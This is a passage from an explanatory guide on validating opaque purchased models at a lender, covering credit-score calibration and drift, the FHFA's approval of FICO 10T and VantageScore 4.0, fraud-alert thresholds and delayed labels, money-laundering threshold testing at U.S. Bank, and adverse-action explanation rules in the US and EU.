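An average can hide two opposite errors. Suppose 4,000 of the loans came through car dealers and 6,000 through the lender's branches. The vendor's rates predict 120 defaults on the dealer loans and 172 on the branch loans, but the lender counted 260 and 140. The score badly understates risk on dealer loans and somewhat overstates it on branch loans. If the lender raised every predicted rate by 37%, it would overcharge its branch customers and still undercharge its dealer customers.

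The validator should repeat the comparison by product, sales channel, loan size and length of credit history. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac planned similar tests on borrowers with thin credit files, newly opened files or a past missed payment. Tests for discrimination need their own methods and come later. The validator should choose the groups in advance, since about two out of 40 can be expected to look unusual by chance, and should check that each group contains enough defaults.

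### Whether the mix of borrowers has changed

Outcomes take two years to arrive, but the lender can check every month whether its applicants' scores are shifting. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. For each score band, the validator subtracts the old share of accounts from the new share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The PSI is the sum of these products across all bands.

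| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 15% | 0.05 × ln(1.5) = 0.020 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.05 × ln(1.25) = 0.011 |
| Third | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Highest | 40% | 30% | −0.10 × ln(0.75) = 0.029 |
| Total | | | 0.060 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 deserves a closer look, and above 0.25 is a large shift. Many banks would therefore not investigate a PSI of 0.06. If each band keeps its actual default rate from the test, however, 10,000 loans with the new mix would produce about 501 defaults instead of 400, a rise of about 25%. The PSI measures how much the mix has changed without accounting for how risky each band is, so the lender should also calculate expected losses.

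The index can also be zero while the score is failing. If petrol prices doubled and borrowers in every band began to default more often, the mix of scores might not change until the missed payments reached the credit files.

### The applicants the bank turned away

A lender has repayment data only on its own borrowers, so it can count defaults but has no direct record of how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

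This gap distorts the tests above. If the lender had refused everyone in the lowest band, 9,000 loans and 250 defaults would remain, and the KS would fall from 44.3 to 34.7. The score would be unchanged, but the lender would be testing it without the easiest cases. A validator should therefore not compare a KS from approved borrowers with a vendor's KS from all applicants.

Missing outcomes also bias comparisons between two scores. FICO describes the problem in a public set of nearly 50 million mortgages bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which historically required a score of at least 620 from an older model, Classic FICO. Hardly anyone below 620 is in the data, so analysts see only part of Classic FICO's range but nearly the full range of any rival. FICO estimates that this can reduce the older score's measured performance by as much as 15%. FICO has an interest in this argument because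 it sells the older score, but the arithmetic is sound. If the car lender tests a new score on borrowers chosen with its current one, the new score will look somewhat better by comparison than it really is.

One remedy is to buy credit bureau records that show how rejected applicants later handled loans from other lenders. Suppose the car lender turned down 5,000 people just below its cut-off and 3,000 of them got a car loan elsewhere. The other 2,000 still have no outcome. The results for the 3,000 are useful but don't represent the whole group, because the other lenders presumably picked the better risks. Those lenders may also have charged higher interest, which makes default more likely.

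Another remedy is to approve a few of them at random. If the lender approved one in 25 of those 5,000 people, it would make 200 extra loans. If 40 defaulted, it could estimate that 20% of the whole group would default, give or take six percentage points. At $8,000 each, those defaults would cost $320,000, less whatever the lender earned on the other loans. The borrowers who defaulted would also be worse off, which is a reason to keep the loans small and limit them to applicants close to the cut-off. But the lender would then learn little about people far below it.

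Some lenders instead estimate the missing outcomes statistically, a practice known as reject inference. The simplest version assumes that rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted ones with the same score. That assumption may be wrong if loan officers turned people down for good reasons that the score doesn't capture. This method also produces no new evidence about whether the score is right.

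### Probing a score whose formula is hidden

Outcomes show whether a score works but not why. Sensitivity analysis gives some idea, but for a bureau score the lender needs the vendor's help, for instance in scoring an invented credit file and several altered versions of it. The results might look like this:

| Change to the invented file | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| A payment 30 days late last month | 655 |
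| The same late payment five years ago | 712 |
| Card balances up from 30% to 80% of the limit | 670 |
| The recent late payment and the higher balances together | 560 |

The validator looks at the direction, size and combined effects of changes to the inputs. Here a recent late payment lowers the score more than an old one, as one would expect. The late payment alone lowers the score by 65 points and the higher balances alone by 50, but together they lower it by 160, not 115. A validator who changed only one input at a time would have missed this. Testing values just above and below suspected thresholds would also be useful, because a tiny difference there might move a score by 30 points.

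Only defaults can show whether the weights are right for car buyers, even if the pattern looks sensible. The bank needs an explanation from the vendor before it calls an odd result an error. For example, paying off a loan can lower a score because it leaves the borrower with fewer active accounts.

Vendors may worry that a customer will run enough of these tests to copy the model. In their 2020 invitation, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac promised not to use developers' data to reverse engineer any score. The car lender could make the same promise and agree on a maximum number of test files.

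If the vendor still refuses, the lender can test how sensitive its own decisions are to errors in the score. Equifax's 2022 coding fault put some consumers' scores off by 25 points, so the lender can add 25 points to every past score and count how many rejections become approvals. If many do, borderline cases need a second check.

### Comparing the score with another model

To benchmark the bought score, the lender runs a second model, called a challenger, on the same borrowers. It could buy a rival score or build a simple model from its own application forms, using the down payment, income, time in the current job and the size of the loan relative to the car's value. The most informative cases are those where the two models' predictions differ. Suppose the bought score puts 500 borrowers in the highest band, where the vendor predicts that 0.8% will default, while the challenger predicts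 6% for the same borrowers. The lender should see about 4 defaults if the vendor is right and 30 if the challenger is. If 27 borrowers defaulted, that would show that the challenger was much more accurate for that group.

Agreement between two bought scores is much weaker evidence than the lender's own loan outcomes. Suppose a lender has made 800 loans to people who earn their living through delivery apps. Both scores predict a default rate of about 2%, or 16 defaults, but the lender counts 48. US credit files generally don't record income, so the scores agreed because both lacked data on how unstable these borrowers' earnings were. Two models can also agree because they share an outdated sample or an unsuitable definition of default.

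The best-known US credit scores, FICO and its main rival VantageScore, draw on much the same information. VantageScore belongs to the three large credit bureaus, and FICO states that both companies' scores have access to the same data. A bank that checks one against the other is therefore comparing two ways of using the same credit files. A challenger model that the bank builds itself may be cruder but still provide a better check, because it includes facts that neither vendor has.

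Scores of similar overall quality can give very different results for one person. Someone with a FICO score of 720 might have a VantageScore anywhere from 660 to 800, according to *FICO isn't the problem. A premature two-score system is*, a National Mortgage News opinion article that draws on work by the AEI Housing Center, a research group at a Washington think tank. A 720 may not stand for the same risk on both scales, so the difference doesn't mean that one score is wrong. The lender should compare the default rates that correspond to each score, and recalculate its old cut-off before applying it to a new score.

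### Turning the results into limits

After these tests, the car lender might approve the score on the following terms:

- It may use the score to rank applicants in both channels, but must set interest rates from its own default figures.
- A loan officer must review dealer applications in the two lowest bands.
- Nobody may use the score for a new product, such as motorcycle loans, until the validator has tested it there.

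US supervisors gave banks much the same advice almost 30 years ago. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quotes Eugene Ludwig, then head of the OCC, as saying that credit scoring models "can be used well or badly". The OCC (1997) told national banks to understand their models thoroughly, use them only for their intended purpose, revalidate them regularly and track how loans performed when staff had overruled the score. If performance got worse, a bank could review its lending strategy, change its cut-off or develop a new model.

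The OCC issued the bulletin because its examiners had found banks using credit scores badly. Some banks had applied scores to products, regions or types of applicant for which the scores were not developed or tested. Others had overridden scores too often, trained their staff too little to monitor performance, or kept records too poor for validation. The bulletin has been withdrawn, but a validator could still use this list to plan a review. Poor records are the most serious of these problems for a bought score. A lender can learn a vendor's method later, but if it didn't save the scores it used in 2023, it may have to pay the vendor to recreate them.

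### The public test of FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0

For nearly 30 years, lenders selling mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supplied scores from Classic FICO. In 2018 Congress required the two companies to validate any credit score they use, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), their regulator, wrote the rules. The resulting validation of models with secret formulas is unusually well documented, but the most important numbers are still not public.

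Under the regulation, which appears in eCFR's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019), a score has to meet three criteria:

- **Accuracy:** it ranks borrowers by their risk of not repaying a mortgage.
- **Reliability:** it stays accurate through the economic cycle, as shown by tests at two or more points.
- **Integrity:** it uses relevant data that reasonably covers a borrower's credit history and financial performance.

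The accuracy criterion tests only how well a score ranks borrowers, so the score in the worked example could meet it despite understating defaults by more than a quarter. Testing only ranking is reasonable for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which can calibrate their own models to a new score. A small bank that takes its default rates straight from the vendor also needs to test whether those rates are accurate.

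Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tested the scores on mortgages they had bought between March 2009 and February 2010 and between July 2016 and June 2017. They sent the borrowers' details to the credit bureaus, which ran each model on archived credit files and returned the scores. The companies matched these scores to repayment records. Developers had to describe their data, statistical techniques and number of variables. The minimum KS was 0.35, or 35 points. The companies set it after analysing how Classic FICO performed on the 2016–17 loans and warned that it applied only to those loans, so the car lender can't adopt 35 as its own pass mark. Each company charged developers an initial $200,000, and Fannie Mae expected to charge up to $450,000 more.

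The test of reliability was probably weaker than it looks. Lenders had become more cautious after the financial crisis, so the 2009–10 loans exclude the worst mortgages of the boom. FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 also use trended data, which records how a borrower's balances change over time. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores*, such data is reliably available from all three bureaus only from April 2013, so both models probably scored the older loans without some of the information they now use.

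#### Results

Developers submitted five models. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended approving only FICO 10T and rejecting the other four, including VantageScore 4.0, according to documents that a trade group obtained under freedom of information law (National Mortgage News, *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*). The FHFA overruled them and approved both FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 in October 2022. It says both exceeded the required thresholds for accuracy, reliability and integrity.

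It has not said by how much. Before the documents came out, eight banking, mortgage and insurance groups had asked for the analyses in a letter, NAFCU's *Data Transparency/Publication*. FICO complains that the released analysis is almost entirely redacted and wants the rest published. Without the rest, outsiders can't tell whether VantageScore 4.0 did poorly in the accuracy tests or whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac thought a second score wasn't worth the trouble. The regulation let them reject a model on grounds such as cost and disruption, so their recommendation alone is not evidence that VantageScore 4.0 ranks borrowers badly.

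FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Analysis of Credit Score Models Was Consistent with Applicable Requirements* (2024) found that agency staff had analysed every factor the regulation required, but had not recorded an explicit conclusion that the approved models were consistent with safe and sound operations. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not told the agency whether each model passed the second stage, which covered business effects. The report took no position on the agency's decision. A bank's validation file can have the same defect if it analyses a model at length but doesn't state whether the model passed.

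#### The dispute over which score predicts better

Analysts have been able to run their own comparisons since July 2024, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published past scores alongside repayment records. VantageScore (2025) claimed that version 4.0 identified 11.2% more defaults than Classic FICO on ten years of these loans. The AEI researchers objected to a larger claim, that it identified up to 49% more defaults in the pre-pandemic period. National Mortgage News reports that they found VantageScore had used only loans with FICO scores of 720 or less, and had compared an average of three bureau scores with a single FICO score chosen by a different rule. On the full sample, Classic FICO was slightly better on two of three measures, and VantageScore 4.0 was marginally better on the third.

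Restricting the sample by the FICO score narrows that score's range and makes it look weaker, just as a cut-off does. But National Mortgage News published a reply to AEI's work that cites analyses by JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Bloomberg Intelligence and the rating agency KBRA that favoured VantageScore 4.0 over Classic FICO. VantageScore's *Missing the Mark* (2024) also criticises an unfavourable comparison by the Urban Institute, another think tank.

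FICO 10T seems to have a clearer lead over VantageScore 4.0, although much of the evidence comes from studies that FICO paid for. The actuarial firm Milliman found FICO 10T stronger on every measure in credit bureau data (Glowacki and Huff, 2026, *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*). Milliman then analysed the public mortgage data, where FICO puts the KS advantage at about 5% outside the pandemic years and over 8% on the most recent loans. These percentages are relative, so on a KS of 44.3 points, 5% is only about 2.2 points, which the car lender would struggle to detect with 400 defaults. The lender might reasonably choose between the scores on price, or on how much each vendor discloses.

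National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Fires Back* reports FICO's complaint that VantageScore stopped counting unpaid medical bills after submitting its model for approval. FICO dates the change to 2023, the year after the FHFA's decision. The change may have been small or even an improvement, but the approved test results are for the earlier version.

#### Letting lenders choose the score

In 2022 the FHFA planned to make lenders supply both new scores with every loan. According to National Mortgage News, the agency reasoned that this would prevent adverse selection, in which lenders pick whichever score makes a borrower look safer. In July 2025 it instead announced that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan.

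*FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) quotes an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage who described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that could save them thousands of dollars. Every score is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A lender that always takes the higher of two scores will more often use one that is too high, so its default rates will exceed those in either score's validation. If the car lender let its loan officers pick between two scores, the validator would have to test that practice as a separate model.

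Competition has benefits in a market that one company has dominated for decades, as the FHFA's supporters can point out, and borrowers with short credit histories may gain from it, but it doesn't remove the selection problem. On 30 September 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adjusted their fees to align pricing across the two scores. This may reduce the gain from picking one score over the other, but the results will take a couple of years to appear in default records.

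#### Where the new scores stand now

All approved lenders have been able to use VantageScore 4.0 since 9 September 2026. According to Once, it appeared on 37% of the conventional loan applications that went through Fannie Mae's underwriting software that month. The FHFA's targets for FICO 10T are December 2027 for pilot lenders to deliver the first loans scored with it and September 2028 for general use. By then, the newest loans in the original test will be more than eleven years old. Finkelstein (2026) reported in July, in *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*, that VantageScore had released version 5.0.

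## Testing a bought fraud or money-laundering model

The car lender could test its credit score because it eventually knew whether each borrower had repaid. It also offers accounts with debit cards, for which it has bought two other opaque models. One scores each payment for fraud while the customer waits. The other is the money-laundering monitor, which flags transactions only after the money has moved. The lender has much less evidence to test these models against. Fraud is rare, customers report it late, and the lender can't tell whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. It seldom finds out whether suspected money laundering was real.

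### Why most fraud alerts are false

Suppose the lender's customers make one million payments in a quarter and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. Stripe's *How we built it*, a large payment processor's account of its fraud model, gives a similar rate for online payments. The lender's model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments:

- True alerts: 80% × 1,000 = 800
- False alerts: 1% × 999,000 = 9,990
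- Share of alerts that are right: 800 / 10,790 = 7.4%

More than nine in ten of the lender's alerts are false, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise that its model clears 99% of honest payments. This happens because the lender's base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent, is low. At a bank with ten times as much fraud, the same model would produce 8,000 true and 9,900 false alerts, so 45% would be right. A vendor could truthfully quote that 45%, but the lender won't get it at its own fraud rate. The validator should ask for the share of fraud caught and the share of honest payments flagged, then use the lender's fraud rate to calculate what share of its alerts would be right.

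The overall ranking measures that work for credit scores are less useful here. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a fraud model at the payments company Ant International, which intervenes in only 0.5% of payments. On a ranking measure closely related to the Gini, all four scored between 90 and 92 out of 100. But the share of fraud they caught within that 0.5% ranged from 14% to 25%, and the version with the best ranking score caught only 16%. Because a bank acts on the highest scores, the validator should test how well the model performs among them.

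### Setting the threshold

The lender can flag fewer honest payments by raising the score at which it stops a payment, but it will then miss more fraud. In the table, each missed fraud costs $400, and the last two columns add $5 or $20 for each customer wrongly stopped.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Honest payments stopped | Share of stops that are right | Total cost at $5 | Total cost at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
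| Low | 900 | 29,970 | 2.9% | $189,850 | $639,400 |
| Middle | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% | $129,950 | $279,800 |
| High | 600 | 1,998 | 23.1% | $169,990 | $199,960 |

The middle threshold is cheapest if a wrong stop costs $5, and the high one if it costs $20. The two cost the same when a wrong stop costs about $10. The vendor can't know this figure, and the bank may not either, because it depends on how many customers phone to complain or switch to another bank's card. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that reputational damage is especially hard to price. A validator should therefore check whether the chosen threshold still makes sense across a range of plausible costs, and should be suspicious if the bank kept the vendor's default.

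If staff review flagged payments instead of blocking them, their time also limits how many the threshold can flag. At ten minutes each, 10,790 alerts would keep nearly four people busy all quarter.

The validator should measure how much stolen money the model catches as well as how many frauds. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested fraud models on payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Compared with a conventional model, one of them caught 5 percentage points more of the frauds but 7.6 points less of the stolen money.

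### Waiting for customers to report fraud

Some customers don't notice a fraudulent payment until they read their statement, and some don't read it for months. Han and colleagues give figures for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud reports that had arrived by late October, 66% came within 30 days, 94% within 90 days and 98% within 120 days. The true percentages are slightly lower, because a few reports were probably still to come.

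If the lender's customers behave the same way, and the lender has counted 131 missed frauds after 30 days, it should expect about 200 in total. A validator who stopped at 131 would conclude that the model had caught 86% of the fraud when it had caught 80%. The lender should measure its own reporting delays and track every payment for the same length of time, as with its loans.

While the bank waits for confirmed outcomes, it can watch for shifts in scores and alert numbers, but these are weak evidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait a "blind period" and warns that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer. Fraudsters also try to make their payments look statistically normal, so a stable mix of scores may only mean that the model is missing the fraud.

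### Releasing some blocked payments at random

If the lender automatically blocked all 10,790 flagged payments, it can't tell how many were legitimate, even after six months, because blocked payments have no outcomes to check. It knows about the 200 frauds that got through because customers complained.

The lender can estimate how many flagged payments are fraudulent by letting a small random share of them through, as it can with rejected loan applicants. Suppose it releases 5%, or about 540 payments, and customers later report 40 as fraud. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so about 800 flagged payments were fraudulent by this estimate. Adding the 200 frauds that the model missed gives 1,000, of which the model caught 80%. Because the sample contains only 40 frauds, the estimate of 800 could be off by about 240 in either direction, so the model's true catch rate could be between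 74% and 84%.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud model, Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. The bank learns more from the doubtful cases, and fewer of them turn out to be fraud. The bank then has to weight each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release, so a payment with a one-in-five chance counts as five. The bank can also use these records to estimate the effect of a higher threshold or to benchmark rival models on the same payments.

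At Stripe, a single released payment could carry a weight of 10,000, so the company's performance figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Repeated attempts also cause problems, because a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat advises releasing or blocking the whole session, since linked attempts aren't independent tests.

In the lender's case, the 40 released frauds would cost $16,000 a quarter at $400 each, while 500 honest customers would get their payments through. Manapat suggests treating the cost as a fixed monthly budget for fraud that the company deliberately accepts. The lender can run the test without seeing inside the model if the lender makes the final decision to block. If the vendor's system does the blocking, the lender needs the vendor to build in the random release.

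Random release is easiest to defend for small card payments that the bank will refund in full. It is unacceptable when a customer could suffer a loss that the bank can't or won't reimburse, such as when a pensioner seems about to wire their life savings to a scammer. A bank also can't release a payment to someone on a sanctions list as an experiment, because the payment is illegal. The bank could limit the test to card payments under $200, but it would then learn little about how the model handles larger ones.

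If the lender can't release a payment, it can phone the customer and ask whether the payment is genuine. This works well for stolen cards but badly for scams, because a customer who trusts the scammer will usually confirm the payment.

Another substitute is to estimate the missing outcomes statistically, as some lenders do for rejected applicants. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) tested several such estimates on a public set of 284,807 card payments, including 492 frauds, and found them good enough for practical use. All the outcomes in that set were known, so the researchers could check the estimates, which a bank can't do for payments it has blocked. Tan and colleagues estimate the outcomes of blocked payments from similar payments that scored just below the threshold and went through. This is reasonable for borderline cases, but less so for the highest scores, where few or no similar payments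 went through.

### Opponents who change their methods

Car buyers don't study a credit score in order to default without warning, but fraudsters do look for payments that a fraud model will miss. In the eighth of the nine weeks that Tan and colleagues examined, 206 of the 235 confirmed frauds belonged to one coordinated attack of many small payments. The conventional model missed much of it. Retraining that model regularly raised the share caught by only 9 percentage points, because even the latest version was older than the attack. (A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent ones did 38 points better.)

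An average over nine weeks would partly hide that failure, so the validator should also report results by week and by type of fraud. Tests on past data should use only the fraud reports that had arrived by the date being tested. Otherwise the results could overstate the model's performance by letting it learn from attacks that nobody had yet reported. Old attacks are worth keeping as test cases, since fraudsters occasionally retry them to see whether the bank still blocks them.

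Old evidence alone can't prove that a model is safe today. Deng (2026) proves this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* by imagining two situations in which the bank has the same records. The payments it now approves automatically are all honest in the first situation and all fraudulent in the second, but no customer has complained yet. The bank can't tell these situations apart without assuming something about how fast fraud changes.

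Deng proposes stating that assumption as a number before looking at the results. Suppose the lender will accept fraud in at most 0.05% of the payments it approves. Random checks put the past rate at no more than 0.03%, and the lender allows for a rise of 0.005 percentage points a month. If the evidence is three months old on average, the total is 0.045% and the model passes. If it is five months old, the total is 0.055%, and the lender should send more payments to staff for review until it has fresher results. The guarantee depends on the monthly allowance, which is a judgement.

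Checks also use staff time that automation is supposed to save. On three public data sets, with simulated checks and no allowance for change, Deng's method let the model decide 67% to 84% of cases. Staff still had to look at 24% to 46%, partly because they also checked some cases the model had decided.

### Models trained on many banks' payments

Vendors often train fraud models on payments pooled from many banks. A thief might try stolen cards from five banks at the same online shop within an hour, and only the vendor would see all five attempts.

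Han and colleagues offer some evidence that data from elsewhere helps. They built a model for small merchants, where most payments came with no customer history. With few fraud labels to learn from, the model caught 4.7% of fraud within the 0.5% limit. It caught 6.1% when the researchers first trained it on the merchants' own payment histories, and 8.7% when they first trained it on histories from a separate shopping business. With more labels, the merchants' own histories worked slightly better. These businesses all used the same payments company, and data pooled from rival banks may be less consistent.

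Pooling changes what the validator can test:

- **Invented cases:** a made-up card has no history at other banks, so its score won't show how the model treats a real one. Past payments with the scores they received at the time are a better test.
- **Overlap:** as with the credit score, the test cases should be newer than the vendor's training data, which may include the lender's own past frauds.
- **Definitions:** one bank may record every disputed payment as fraud, including those from customers who simply regret a purchase. The lender should ask what the vendor counts.
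- **Membership:** if a large bank leaves the pool, scores may shift even though nothing has changed at the lender.

The validator should also ask whether the vendor's clients release any blocked payments at random. If none do, the vendor will train the model's next version on data that lacks most of the fraud the current version catches. Manapat describes a retrained model that performed much worse than its predecessor for this reason, and says people often blame such a decline on fraudsters changing their tactics.

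### Testing a money-laundering monitor around its threshold

A US bank must report suspicious activity it finds to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, but it rarely learns whether a crime took place. Validators therefore usually call an alert productive if an investigator decides to report it. This measures how well the model agrees with the bank's investigators, who can also be wrong.

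Suppose the lender's monitor scores accounts from 0 to 100 each month and sends those scoring 70 or more to investigators. The validator samples accounts on both sides of that threshold.

In above-the-line testing, the validator reviews 300 alerts that scored 70 to 74, just above the alert threshold of 70. If only two led to a report, the lender could consider raising the threshold to give investigators more time for stronger cases. In below-the-line testing, the validator randomly picks 300 accounts that scored 65 to 69, which nobody would normally review, and mixes them with ordinary alerts so that investigators can't tell them apart. If 30 of them lead to reports, the threshold is too high, and the validator should also sample the next band down.

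This test lets no extra money through, because the monitor only checks payments after they happen. But the lender needs scores for accounts that produced no alert. Some products may not supply these by default, so the lender should ask for them before signing the contract.

#### When the sample contains nothing suspicious

If investigators find no suspicious case among the 300 accounts below the line, the true rate is probably under 1%. Under the rule of three, finding no hits in *n* cases puts the true rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If at least 1% of the accounts were suspicious, the chance of picking 300 with none suspicious would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

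The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The validator chose the accounts at random from the group in question. The result covers scores from 65 to 69 in that period, and says nothing about accounts scoring 40.
- The cases are independent. If the 300 accounts belong to 30 business groups with ten accounts each, the sample may be worth little more than 30 cases, and the limit rises towards 10%.
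- Investigators recognise suspicious activity when they see it. If they miss half of it, the limit doubles to 2%.
- The validator fixed the sample size in advance and found nothing at all. One suspicious case in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Even a valid result may not be good enough. If 20,000 accounts fall in the band, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 200 suspicious accounts.

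### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank ran this kind of test for about five years and then stopped. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes how the bank monitored transactions with SearchSpace, a commercial system. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set one of the system's main tools to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, regardless of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped alerts from six of its 22 detection rules.

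From 2007 the bank sampled cases just below the limits on its rules. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, on average, half the transactions they had reviewed over the previous year had led to a report, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). Some employees wanted more alerts, but the bank ended the testing in April 2012. It had only about 30 investigators for more than $340 billion in assets, and the caps let it avoid hiring more.

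In 2014 a consultant sampled 97 accounts that had scored too low for an alert from the capped tool and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 21 of them. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 15% and 31%, so even this small sample was enough to show that the limit was badly wrong.

Sampling below the line would have missed some problems. Another setting blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after one of the rules had flagged it, however suspicious the account looked. The consultant estimated that this had suppressed as many as 6,000 productive alerts in 2013. The bank also never fed Western Union transfers by non-customers into the system, so the system never scored them. A validator should therefore list every setting that can suppress an alert, and compare the number of transactions in the bank's payment records with the number that reached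 the system.

The bank's validation was also poor. In 2010 the OCC found that the person who had validated SearchSpace wasn't independent of it. For later reviews, the system's manager wrote the validation and asked a colleague to sign it. The manager told the colleague that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and that "you are sufficient" until a regulator required one.

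FinCEN fined the bank $185 million. When the bank rechecked parts of the period, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth $719 million. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

### What supervisors have asked for

In the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), the federal agencies accepted that money-laundering models need different tests, partly because banks lack information about true outcomes. They noted that most of these models favour coverage over efficiency, so a bank might accept more false alerts in order to miss less. They considered it prudent to test thresholds periodically and to have the monitoring system independently validated. They wanted banks that buy a model to learn enough from the vendor to understand how it works, and to tailor it to their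 own risks. A vendor's default threshold would rarely count as tailored without some work by the bank.

The statement was never binding, and the OCC and the other agencies did not change the law that U.S. Bank broke when they withdrew it in April 2026. The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme and an independent function to test it, whether or not the bank's monitoring system counts as a model. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include a proposed rule, dated 7 April, that may change these programme requirements.

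New York has a binding and more detailed rule for the institutions its financial regulator supervises. According to *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021), a bank must test its whole transaction monitoring system before and after it goes live, including, as relevant, data mapping, detection logic and model validation. It must also document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them. For the separate systems that check names against sanctions lists, the text of the rule on Justia requires the bank to keep analyzing whether the thresholds still fit its risks.

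The rule also covers how a bank selects vendors. The board or a senior officer must certify compliance by 15 April each year, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016) explains. If the car lender had a New York charter, the person signing would need to know why the monitor's threshold was 70, beyond the fact that the vendor set it.

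## Explaining decisions and checking them for discrimination when the model is secret

The credit score the car lender bought ranked its borrowers well, but a lender can still break the law when using such a score. US lenders must be able to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, and they must not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age. Both duties come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. The lender has these duties even if only the vendor knows how the score works.

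### What lenders must tell refused applicants

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give its main reasons or explain how to ask for them. "Your score was too low" does not count as a reason under Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough.

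The reasons must also match the stage at which the application failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender must name factors in the score. The car lender sends dealer applications in the two lowest score bands to a loan officer. When the officer refuses one, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

Vendors usually deliver a credit score with a few reason codes because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a score they relied on. The CFPB warns that disclosing those factors does not satisfy ECOA. If a lender refused someone over a small down payment, for example, codes about missed card payments would explain the score but not the refusal.

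CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse decision, and that failing to understand their own method was no defence. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not just tick the closest reason on a sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague.

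*CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (Mogilnicki and Stein, 2023) objected that the second circular contradicted existing law and created uncertainty. The objection has some merit regarding the level of detail required. The bureau wanted a lender that cut credit limits because of customers' shopping to name, for example, the type of shop, which is more specific than a reason such as "length of residence". The example about professions is easier to defend, since profession and income are different factors.

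The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance while reviewing it. The regulation and the official interpretation stayed in force. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, confirms that the section on notices did not change. Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons, even when they use opaque models. The bureau may be less keen to enforce this duty, but at $8 billion in assets the car lender answers to its banking supervisor on this law anyway, and refused applicants can sue.

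### What applicants can learn in the European Union

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) put more of the burden on the company that calculates the score. Both concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

The first case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), arose after a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in the National Law Review. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the bureau would not have to. The GDPR allows such automated decisions only if they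 are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

The second case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* says the customer is entitled to an explanation rather than the algorithm itself. A formula the customer couldn't follow would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, for example that their score would have been 668 instead of 640 without last year's missed payment.

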